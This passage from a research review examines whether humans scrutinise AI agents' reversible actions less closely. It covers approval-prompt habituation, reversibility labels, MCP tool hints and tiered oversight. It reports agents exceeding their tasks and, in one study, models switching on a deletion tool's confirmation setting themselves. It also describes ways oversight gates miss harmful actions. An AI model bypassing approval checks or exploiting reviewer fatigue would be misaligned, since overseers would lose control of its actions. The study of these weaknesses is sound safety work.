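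Some researchers expect people to check reversible AI actions less closely, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses ways of rolling back what agents do, predicts that users would have less incentive to monitor their agents if rollbacks were readily available. Whoever runs the rollback system would then bear the consequences of the users' inattention. Bhatia and Neuman have a similar worry about developers.

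Other studies are related to this question but don't answer it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count how often a rule based on reversibility would have triggered an approval request, but no person answered those requests. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, compared tasks that differed in reversibility, privacy and stakes at once. They say a follow-up experiment should hold the stakes constant and separately vary whether people can reverse an action and whether outsiders can see it.

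### What practitioners say they do

Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. When the request involved deletion, 69.2% said they were less likely to grant permission, and 23.4% said they would never grant it.

These answers fit the idea that people approve more readily when they can undo a mistake, but they have other possible explanations. An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits how far damage can spread but doesn't necessarily make it reversible. An agent can still permanently destroy a day's work inside one. People may also relax in a sandbox because they keep nothing important there. Deletion is harder to undo than many other actions, but it can also do more harm.

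Most of these answers are about willingness to approve, but two findings are closer to how carefully people check. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain more control over the machine. In the interviews, three of the 18 practitioners said they paid less attention in a controlled environment. They relaxed because they relied on the sandbox to contain the agent, though the sandbox wasn't an undo function.

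None of the survey results compares deletions that people can undo with ones they can't. Salerno and colleagues conclude that practitioners do consider whether they can undo an action, and one interview shows why this might not make them careless. The practitioner used backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so that mistakes would be recoverable. The practitioner was still cautious about deletion, asked the agent to explain proposed deletions, and preferred to delete things manually. An agent had once asked this practitioner for permission to delete the whole C drive, and that experience may have had more influence than the backups did.

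Survey answers also don't reliably predict what people do when a prompt appears. Before Yan's simulated day, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should take automatically, ask about or never take. Some were later asked to approve actions that went beyond the assigned task and were of a kind they had said it should never take. They approved 24 of those 56 actions, though they may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details.

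### An email and a submission check

Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages, change files and run commands. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales. The table shows the average ratings most relevant to approval.

| Task | Classed as | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
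|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

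Students trusted the agent least with the email and wanted to approve it in advance much more than the other tasks. Irreversibility alone does not seem enough to explain this. The submission check was also irreversible, and the researchers rated its stakes higher than the email's, but students were about as relaxed about it as they were about the schedule.

This is probably because the agent did nothing irreversible during the submission check. It picked out the right file, which the student could look at before submitting. The email was therefore the only task in which the agent itself did something the student couldn't undo. It was also the only one whose result reached another person, and the one the students thought the agent had done least well. Any of these differences could have lowered their trust. Pochampally and colleagues title one of their findings "Irreversibility, Not Stakes,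 Drives Trust Withdrawal", but later acknowledge that their design can't show which difference mattered most.

This version of OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students, and all 20 mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The 4.65 rating may therefore partly reflect surprise at this behavior. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so experience with the agent could also have affected the ratings.

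The table's last column is the most relevant to scrutiny. Students wanted to check the email slightly more than the other results, but the differences between tasks weren't statistically significant. Neither were the differences in how much supervision they thought each task required. A sample of 20 could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the students' wish to be asked varied far more between tasks than their wish to check.

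Someone can insist that an agent ask before sending anything, then approve each message without reading it. Pochampally and colleagues measured whether students wanted an approval prompt, but didn't observe how students behaved when they got one.

### A deletion marked as permanent

Yan's study does show how people answered prompts, one of which mentioned permanence. The agent proposed seven actions beyond the assigned task, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet. If people look for signs that they can't undo an action, they should have been especially reluctant to approve that deletion.

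Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 approved the deletion. The same number allowed each of three other actions, which were buying $12 of travel insurance, reading their bank transactions and reading their private messages. Across this group and two others that received fewer prompts, people approved the deletion in 42% of the prompts that proposed it, compared with 43% for an airport lounge pass and 49% for the insurance.

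They were most reluctant to approve a public post saying that the user was travelling, which they approved 32% of the time. This fits the idea that people are wary of actions others can see. However, they approved a phone call to the airport 90% of the time, although nobody can take back a phone call either.

This is weak evidence about reversibility. The seven actions differed in many ways, and an old timesheet may not have seemed worth keeping. Some of the other actions were hard to reverse too, such as an agent reading private messages. Participants also knew the day was a simulation and that they couldn't lose a real file. The result shows at most that the word "permanently" did not make the deletion stand out from other unrequested actions.

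The simulated day did include a more reversible deletion, in which the agent moved a promotional email to the trash. But the user had asked for that, so comparing it with the timesheet deletion wouldn't separate the effect of reversibility from the effect of the action being part of the task. A better comparison would have the agent offer to move the same timesheet to the trash for some participants and to delete it permanently for others.

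### What repetition does

The best-supported reason why people check agents' requests less has nothing to do with undo. They see too many of them.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, the product it was arguing for, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Most of the commands were therefore recognisable as dangerous, at least to software built for that purpose.

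The decline looks like habituation, but its cause is less clear than the decline itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw it after ten. They might have worked faster and read less from the start.

The figures also don't show whether testers became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or only more willing to approve. Suppose that early in a session they blocked 3% of harmless commands, the same share of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use. Their d′ would be about 0.93. If they still blocked 3% after 50 prompts, their d′ would have fallen to about 0.24, and they would barely be telling the two kinds apart. If they blocked only 0.5% by then, their d′ would still be about 0.93, and they would only have become more willing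 to approve.

The testers had other reasons to relax. They were working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own programs, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Many may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage, and so checked strange commands less carefully than they would on their own laptops. Overall, 13.6% of them caught the command. That share might be higher at work, but the setting doesn't explain why it fell as the session went on.

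Anthropic didn't vary whether testers thought they could undo the commands, so the experiment doesn't show how much that belief matters. It does suggest that by the fiftieth prompt, people may be checking so little that the belief could make little difference.

Some users go further and avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of command-line users have written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking.

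### Rejected plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely.

This seems to count against the idea that people check reversible decisions less closely. A plan is among the most reversible things users approve, because nothing has happened yet and they can change course later. A command may delete something a second after they approve it. If reversibility mainly determined how closely users check, they should check commands more closely than plans.

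Rejection rates can't settle whether people check reversible actions less closely, though. A user may reject a plan that contains no mistake because she has thought of a better one or wants to add a detail. She also sees far fewer plans than prompts, and can judge a plan written in ordinary language more easily than a command. Plans may also need changing more often than commands do.

Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, on a scale from 0 (a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). The scale is practical for finding serious incidents, but it combines damage and reversibility in one score, so it couldn't show whether approvers respond to how much damage an action does or to whether it can be reversed.

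### Fewer prompts, more approvals

Yan compared three approval methods and did not find that people who saw fewer prompts judged each one better. They should have judged better if the number of prompts were all that mattered.

One group approved all 18 actions individually. In another, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and asked about the other ten. People in the last group first set rules to allow, forbid or be asked about spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts on average.

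| Approval method | Average number of prompts | Prompts for overreach that people approved | All overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model screens the actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who had a model screening actions for them had particular reason to be suspicious of each prompt, because the instructions said that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Seven of their ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who had to review every action. They still approved slightly more of the overreach than the other group did.

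The people who had set rules approved the most. More overreach also went ahead in this group when Yan counted the actions their rules had settled automatically, so the different selection of prompts they saw doesn't fully explain the result. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, but the difference was at least as large among those who joined during the original random assignment.

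Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may be too few for habituation to matter much. The result suggests that people can approve more for reasons other than fatigue. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. That would be a form of risk compensation, and an undo note could work similarly. But Yan didn't ask people why they approved, and they may have had other reasons. All three groups said they felt highly in control, so the people who let the most overreach through didn't seem to notice any loss of protection.

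### Approving code over several months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed real approvers for longer, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When an AI agent writes a change to a program, it submits the change as a pull request, which a person reviews before the change becomes part of the program. The researchers analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests over about seven months.

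The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between them. The rates are low because reviewers can also comment without approving or rejecting. When the researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths, the approval rate was 27.9% in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Over the same span, the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

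In January 2025, people working on these projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of humans' changes. By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than humans', so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. If length is a fair guide to difficulty, easier work doesn't explain the rise in approvals of agents' changes either, because they weren't getting shorter.

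Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, and so would leave as many comments. This doesn't follow, because a comment usually points out something to fix. If the agents were writing better code, a reviewer who read every line would approve more of it and comment less. Better code would also explain why the people whose approval rates rose most were the ones whose comments fell most.

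The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, and that the agents received updates during the period. They tried to allow for this by separating each reviewer's experience from the date, and found that approval rose with experience. But experience and date increase together, and they are hard to separate when half of the reviewers had about 17 reviews or fewer. Better evidence comes from people who reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (between 8.7 and 9.8 points), so improvement in a single agent probably doesn't explain the rise, though improvement in all three could.

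Researchers can easily mistake slow responses for careful ones. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, but this was measured from when the agent submitted the change, so most of the extra time may have passed before anyone looked at it.

Reversibility can't easily explain the change over time. Programmers can usually restore the previous version of a program after accepting a bad edit, and that was as true in the first month as in the last. Reviewers may have come to rely more on being able to undo edits after seeing how easily their colleagues fixed mistakes, but nobody asked them, so the records don't show whether this happened.

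### When users see a mistake

As users gain experience with an agent, they can stop reading its permission prompts out of habituation, because the prompts all look alike, or out of trust, because they believe the agent is usually right. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey described both. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had been quite concerned about permissions but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming. When asked about overseeing agents more generally, 31.8% said they oversaw an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.

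In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, several participants said they checked later work more thoroughly after noticing an error or learning that they had failed a task. The effect didn't last. Mistakes should lower trust in the agent, and its apparent successes afterward may have restored that trust. But a mistake could also break a habit by making people alert again, so this doesn't prove that trust was the cause. One participant suspected a trap in the questions, which wouldn't happen in ordinary work.

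If seeing mistakes keeps people checking, an undo function could make them check less, regardless of what they believe about it. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, notices the mistake, and restores the folder before the user finds out. She loses nothing, but she also doesn't see the mistake that would have made her read the agent's next request more carefully. Telling users about rollbacks might prevent this, though nobody seems to have tested it.

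Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also checked less when the stakes were low, when they had little time, and when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. People can miss a harmful action even when they are trying to catch it, because they lack the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests on a conventional screen and 24.2% on one that also explained how the request related to the agent's earlier steps. The researchers didn't vary reversibility, so most of the people who approved unsafe requests on the conventional screen presumably did so for reasons other than reversibility.

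### Four reasons to check less

Any of the reasons in the table might lead a user to approve the deletion of a folder without opening the list of files. The log would look the same in each case, but what should make her start checking again depends on the reason.

| Explanation | Why she doesn't open the list | What should make her open it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She has answered dozens of prompts like this one | A prompt that looks different, or a long break |
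| Trust | The agent has been right every time so far | Seeing the agent make a mistake |
| Low stakes | She thinks the reports are worthless | Learning that the folder holds signed contracts |
| Perceived reversibility | She thinks she can restore the folder | Learning that the folder has no backup |

Low stakes and reversibility are especially easy to confuse, since both mean that a mistake would do little harm. But a deleted folder can be valuable and easy to restore, or worthless and impossible to restore. Of the researchers who have studied AI approvals, only Pochampally and colleagues tried to include such a case, and the agent did nothing irreversible in their high-stakes task.

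The explanations can also work together. An undo note may raise users' trust in the agent, much as a generous return policy seems to raise shoppers' opinion of the goods. A randomised experiment could show that the note made users check less, but not whether they were relying on the undo function or on the agent's designers. To distinguish between the two, researchers could include some requests without a note. If users also checked those less carefully, the note would have raised their trust in the agent generally.

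Habituation could also hide an effect of the note. If the note appears on nearly every prompt, users may stop noticing it, and an experiment that runs for hundreds of prompts might find no difference between people with and without it, even if it mattered for the first twenty. In a short experiment, the note's novelty might make people look at the prompt more closely, so the note could seem harmless or even helpful. Giving the comparison group an equally new but irrelevant line would control for this novelty effect.

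### How large a direct test would have to be

Anthropic's figures on how rarely people catch a dangerous command give a rough idea of how many participants a direct test of an undo note would need.

Suppose each person sees one planted command, and 13.6% of those without an undo note catch it. If the note cut that share in half, researchers would need about 310 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a cut of only a quarter would take about 1,400 per group. Late in a session, when only 5% of people without the note catch the command, detecting even a halving would take about 900 per group.

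Apart from Anthropic's, all the behavioural experiments described here on approving agents' actions had fewer than 120 participants. Experiments this small would usually miss the note's effect on whether people catch a single command, unless that effect was very large, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the note is safe.

Researchers could use fewer people by planting several harmful requests for each person, as Yan did. But people who see seven doubtful actions among 18 in a day have more reason to be suspicious than a real user who has seen only harmless requests for a month. They might therefore keep checking despite the note when the real user would not. Recording whether people open the list of files would also help, because even harmless requests would then provide some evidence about scrutiny.

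## When is it right to check a reversible action less?

People can reasonably check an action less when a mistake would be easy to undo and someone would notice it in time. But a reviewer who relaxes over an action that turns out to be permanent can lose far more than she saves by hurrying. Lighter checking therefore makes sense only if the labels that mark actions as reversible are almost always right, and the little evidence about such labels is not reassuring.

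### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made a well-known case for lighter checking in the company's shareholder letter for 2015. He called decisions that can't be undone "one-way doors" and said people should make them slowly, after consulting others. He considered most decisions reversible, or "two-way doors", and wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to make those quickly. *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) quotes his warning that big companies tend to use the slow process for everything, which makes them sluggish, timid and less inventive. He asked "so what if you're wrong?" about reversible decisions in the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*

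Whether a reversible action needs less checking depends on what happens before it is undone. Taking a hospital's booking system offline for an hour is reversible, but patients may miss appointments in that hour. Deleting an old screenshot for good is irreversible and hardly matters. Neither example fits Bezos's scheme well, because his one-way doors are both consequential and irreversible. Amazon's letter for 2024 defines two-way doors more carefully, limiting them to decisions where going back has few or no consequences. A quick decision is justified when a mistake would do little harm, and being able to undo the mistake is only one reason the harm might be small.

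Bezos offered no data, and he acknowledged in a footnote that what he had seen was biased, because companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions go out of business before they get large. Anyone looking at large companies will therefore mostly see too much caution. People who approve agents' actions seem to be too careless instead. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that they treated almost every action as reversible.

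A better argument for checking reversible actions less is that attention is limited. A user who spends a minute checking a folder she can restore has one less minute to check a bank transfer. If habituation is a real problem, every unnecessary prompt also makes her a little less likely to read the next one.

### How long should a reviewer look?

A simple model can show how much less checking a reversible action needs. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the reasoning and isn't a guide to how long anyone should spend on a real prompt.

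Suppose a request is harmful with probability p, and a harmful request escapes t seconds of review with probability e^(−t/τ). The constant τ describes how quickly the reviewer finds faults. If τ is 20 seconds, she misses 37% of faults after 20 seconds and 14% after 40. A fault that escapes costs Λ on average, and her time costs w per second. The expected cost of a request is then:

cost = wt + pΛe^(−t/τ)

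One more second of review costs w and reduces the expected loss by (pΛ/τ)e^(−t/τ). She should stop when the two are equal, which gives the best review time:

t* = τ ln(pΛ/(wτ))

If this is negative, even the first second costs more than it saves, and she shouldn't review the request at all.

Take p = 0.02, τ = 20 seconds and w = $0.03, or $108 an hour.

| What happens if a fault gets through | Average cost (Λ) | Best review time |
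|---|---|---|
| It causes a permanent loss of $5,000 | $5,000 | 102 seconds |
| Someone always undoes it for $50 | $50 | 10 seconds |
| Someone notices in time to undo it for $50 in 90% of cases, and the rest cost $5,000 | $545 | 58 seconds |
| The label promises a $50 undo, but 5% of such labels are false and those faults cost $5,000 | $297.50 | 46 seconds |

The first two rows support Bezos. A reviewer who can reliably undo a fault for $50 should spend about a tenth as long on the request as she would if the loss were permanent. She will miss 60% of the faults in ten seconds, but the short check is still the right choice. A researcher who planted faults in reversible requests and counted how many the reviewer caught could easily mistake this for carelessness. If undoing a fault cost less than $30, the reviewer should approve the request without looking.

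She should also need more suspicion before blocking a reversible request. If wrongly blocking a harmless request costs $10 in delay and approving a harmful one would cost $5,000, she should block whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above 0.2%. If approving a harmful one would cost $50, she should block only when the chance is above about 17%.

The savings from checking less disappear quickly once undoing an action becomes less certain. If people notice only 90% of faults in time, the best review time rises from 10 to 58 seconds.

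Labeling an action reversible when it can't be fully undone does the same damage. If 5% of labels are false, a reviewer who trusts them and stops after 10.2 seconds incurs an expected cost of $3.88 per action, against $1.98 at the best review time. Ignoring the labels and spending the full 102 seconds on every action would cost her less, at $3.11. Even if only 1% of the labels were false, she should review for 24 seconds, more than twice as long as if they were all true.

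Labels matter this much because one error costs far more than the other. Spending 102 seconds on a truly reversible action wastes about $2.17, while spending 10 seconds on a truly permanent one costs an extra $56.64. Bezos was worried about the first error, and he may be right for a company that makes it thousands of times a day. But with these numbers, someone with no labels should prefer the slow process for everything unless fewer than about one action in 27 is irreversible.

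Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful, such as that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any fault. If the screen doesn't show that the folder is on a shared drive, another minute of looking won't help, and she should block the request or copy the folder first. The result also depends heavily on τ. If a request is hard to read and τ is 40 seconds, the best review time rises to 177 seconds for the $5,000 loss but falls to zero for the $50 fault, where looking is no longer worth the trouble.

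The 5% also has to be the share of harmful requests that have false labels, which could be higher than the share among all requests. For example, an agent that has picked the wrong folder may well also be wrong about whether that folder has a backup.

### How often are the labels right?

Waghmare and Sufi propose a scale of five classes. A higher number means that an action is harder to undo.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule for the agent |
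|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step with a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
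| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the result | Never act without approval |

They drafted classes for 536 tools. Most (333) change nothing, and 115 are irreversible. Only 31 are restorable, the class for which an undo button works as people expect.

Sufi's review kept 75 of 148 draft labels and lowered only six. It changed the labels of restorable tools the most, raising 30 of 31: 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. If those last five tools really were mislabeled as restorable, and mistakes with the other 26 still cost $50 each, the best review time in the model would be about 67 seconds.

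But this did not test whether independent raters agree. Sufi, who helped write the paper, mostly approved an AI system's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI system had overlooked that a browser search tool could write its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi had planned to compare three people's ratings but did not.

The 51% match rate may also make the draft look worse than it is, because the review covered every restorable and compensable tool but only about a tenth of the tools that change nothing. Weighting each class by its size would give a match rate of roughly 74%. Neither figure measures how many labels are right, since the reviewer could be wrong too. Many of the differences came from the rater's assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change or who could reverse it.

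Testing whether undo works is more informative than asking for another opinion. Waghmare and Sufi did this with files, databases, web browsers and Git. The draft label for saving a new version in Git was "restorable". The documented undo command worked in ordinary cases, but if a colleague had since saved another version, it removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. In a database, the change became final before the tool reported back, so the usual rollback command could not undo it.

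Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Any single reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

Some recovery methods did better than restoring the old state. When someone had changed a different paragraph after the agent's edit, a method that compared all three versions of the file removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four tests. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Each of these tests used only two to four examples, chosen to examine a particular claim.

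Even a perfect undo leaves some effects behind. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, studied automatic edits to the instructions of a simulated airline customer-service agent. Restoring a saved copy of the instructions returned the agent to its old behaviour, but when the system had no saved copy and had to write the undo itself, the agent behaved measurably differently. Three of the edits, while in use, changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation (95% interval 8% to 27%). Some tasks went better and some worse, but restoring the old instructions wouldn't help a customer whose booking the agent had already mishandled. The $50 in the model should include everything that goes wrong before the undo.

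Wang and Qi argue that easy rollback can never make up for a weak check, because a system would keep making bad changes and reversing them. In the model, easy rollback can make up for a weak check if mistakes are cheap enough. But even cheap mistakes add up. If 2% of requests are harmful and each harmful one costs $50 to undo, approving everything unread costs an average of $1 per request, slightly more than the 91 cents it costs to review each request for ten seconds.

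### Who supplies the label?

The maker of a tool is an obvious source of information about whether its actions can be undone. Many agents use tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server provides the tools, and a host, the application the user works in, passes on the agent's requests. The server can attach hints to each tool, including whether it only reads data and whether it is destructive.

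The destructive hint doesn't quite measure reversibility. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a documentation page for programmers, contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. But sending an email is additive and can't be undone, while overwriting a file is destructive and may be easy to reverse if the system keeps old versions.

Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from the draft labels for 118 of them. No combination of hints corresponded to "compensable". In 20 cases, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the draft label required, and in 41 it would have added one that the draft label didn't require.

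A hint can also be false. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can be labeled read-only and still delete the user's files, so hosts should distrust hints from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked during its design how a host could use information it couldn't rely on. The compromise was to let each host decide how much weight to give the hints, and to assume that a tool without hints may be destructive.

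*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found that 58.8% had no hints. Of the servers that offered any tools, 72 provided hints for every tool and 122 provided none.

Most hosts don't use the hints that mark a tool as destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what 41 open-source hosts and developer kits do by default when an agent calls an ordinary tool. Seven ask the user for approval and 32 have no approval step, and in these 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Of the other two, one decides from the hints and one uses a language model to classify the request. Some server developers leave out their own confirmation because they expect the host to ask, much as approvers may relax when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

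Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless the hints marked a tool as safe. Across 25 applications paired with a sample of destructive tools, the share of pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their makers had marked as read-only or non-destructive.

This is close to the 5% of false labels in the model, but it is the share of destructive tools that carry a safe label. A reviewer needs to know the share of safe labels that are false, which could be much lower if most tools with a safe label really are safe. Asking more often would also raise the share of prompts among tools that look destructive but aren't from 32.5% to 82.6%, which could make users less attentive to all prompts.

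The agent could label its own actions. It has information the toolmaker lacks, such as which folder it is about to delete, and may be able to check for a backup. But if it has misunderstood the task, its label may be wrong for the same reason. Yao and colleagues tested a deletion tool that required a confirmation setting, and in all five hosts that ran it, the model switched the setting on itself. They don't count a confirmation that the model can give itself as human approval.

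Using a separate classifier to judge whether an action is reversible avoids relying on the agent's own judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses written rules that take into account what the agent is asking a tool to do, and it treats any request it doesn't recognise as irreversible. It gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows them.

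Language models may be reasonably good at judging whether a tool is destructive if they can read its code. In Yao and colleagues' study, two people agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless. This kind of mistake does less harm than the opposite one, but five cases are too few to show that models usually err on the side of caution.

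A system can also make a "reversible" label true by saving a copy before the agent acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the action counts as restorable only once the system has confirmed the copy, and otherwise keeps its original class. The scheme would have spared users little work in the recorded agent runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed. Of 59 additions to files, only 15 met the conditions for a private copy, and just one of those 15 was in a run without an attack.

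Reversibility labels wouldn't have reduced the number of approval prompts in those runs either. Waghmare and Sufi's full set of rules would have triggered 1,904 prompts in the 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something.

### When the label decides whether anyone looks

Some systems use reversibility to decide whether a person sees an action at all. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe one called GuardedAct, which repairs failures in large online services. A language model proposes repairs, and a simulation estimates how much each would disrupt other parts of the service, which they call its blast radius. GuardedAct then calculates:

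rollback confidence = 1 − (B/B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident, and r is a reversibility score for that type of repair. If the result is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the repair without asking anyone. The formula determines the last column of the table.

| Type of repair | Reversibility score (r) | Largest blast radius that avoids human review |
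|---|---|---|
| Returning to an earlier configuration | 0.90 | No limit |
| Limiting the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of B_max |
| Shifting traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of B_max |
| Draining a service of work | 0.20 | 50% of B_max |
| Restarting a service | 0.10 | 44% of B_max |

Returning to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90, so nobody reviews it, however many services the simulation expects it to disrupt. This puts a lot of trust in a score that Cai and colleagues set from 30 labelled recoveries spread across five types of repair. If the score is wrong for a particular service, no reviewer will catch the error.

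Comparing each repair with the worst proposal in the same incident is also risky, because if the model proposes one disastrous restart, a bad one may look mild enough to run automatically.

In 500 trials on a test application, GuardedAct disrupted 5.2% of the services that had been healthy, compared with 25.6% without its safeguards, and sent 35% of actions to a person. Some of this improvement came from the simulation rather than the reversibility score. GuardedAct's attempts to reverse repairs that went wrong succeeded 90% of the time. If each of the other 10% led to a permanent $5,000 loss, the human review time given by the model would be 58 seconds rather than zero.

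*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule that blocks any change the system can't find a good enough way to undo. A person writes down in advance how each action could be undone and how much would be lost. The system then scores the recovery by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove the recovery would work.

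A rule that blocks hard-to-undo actions was tested with six AI models in three customer-service settings, and it improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the model that scored highest without the rule fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with it. This may be because customers often want things that are hard to undo. Blocking such actions prevents some mistakes but also some of the work, and the task scores don't measure how much harm the rule prevented.

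A "reversible" label must be more reliable to justify skipping review than to justify shortening it. With the model's figures, even if undoing a mistake involved no loss, approving without review would be right only if at most 0.6% of harmful requests labelled reversible did permanent harm, either because the label was false or because nobody noticed the harm in time.

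## How should an approval screen say that an action can be undone?

An approval screen should probably show what the user can restore, how, and by what date, instead of just calling the action "reversible". This is an inference from experiments on other features of approval screens, since none of them varied what people read about undo. Designers also often use reversibility to decide which actions a system should ask about at all.

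### Asking only about some actions

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, carries out medium-risk ones but notifies someone, and must wait for approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes much the same tiers. Its examples of actions that need no approval include searching the web and reading files, and its example of a notice tells the user that the agent has put an email in her Drafts folder.

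These tiers can save many prompts, but mostly because agents spend much of their time reading. In the 1,209 harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, agents made 8,761 tool calls. Prompting only for calls that changed something would have let 78% of all calls through. Taking reversibility into account as well wouldn't have removed any more prompts.

Reading can also lead to permanent harm. An agent that has seen private data can leak it by including it in a request to a website, and nobody can undo the leak. In the 29 recorded attacks where Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action, a rule requiring approval only for changes would have produced a prompt in 18. Their own rules also require approval before an agent that has read data contacts an outside address not on an approved list. These rules would have produced a prompt in all 29, with hardly any more prompts in the harmless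 runs. The 11 extra cases depend on counting web visits as possible leaks, and a reviewer would still have had to refuse each request. But the result suggests that tiers should depend on what the agent has already done as well as the type of action that comes next (inferred).

Tiers also change which requests reach a reviewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and 600 are reversible, including 10 of the harmful ones. If the agent carries out the reversible ones without asking, the reviewer sees 400 requests, 40 of them harmful. The harmful share rises from one in 20 to one in 10, which might keep her alert. She could also spend two and a half times as long on each request in the same total time.

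A reviewer who sees fewer prompts may not use the time saved to check the rest more carefully. In Yan's study, people who saw fewer prompts because a model screened the actions first didn't block more of the agent's overreach. The remaining requests may also be harder to judge. AWS recommends automatically filtering out clear violations so that reviewers see only the ambiguous cases, but a reviewer who never sees a blatant mistake may forget that the agent makes them.

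*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a system could also learn what to ask about, and stop asking about web searches, for instance, if the user always approves them. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If a user approves everything without reading the requests, a system that learns from her approvals will stop asking for them.

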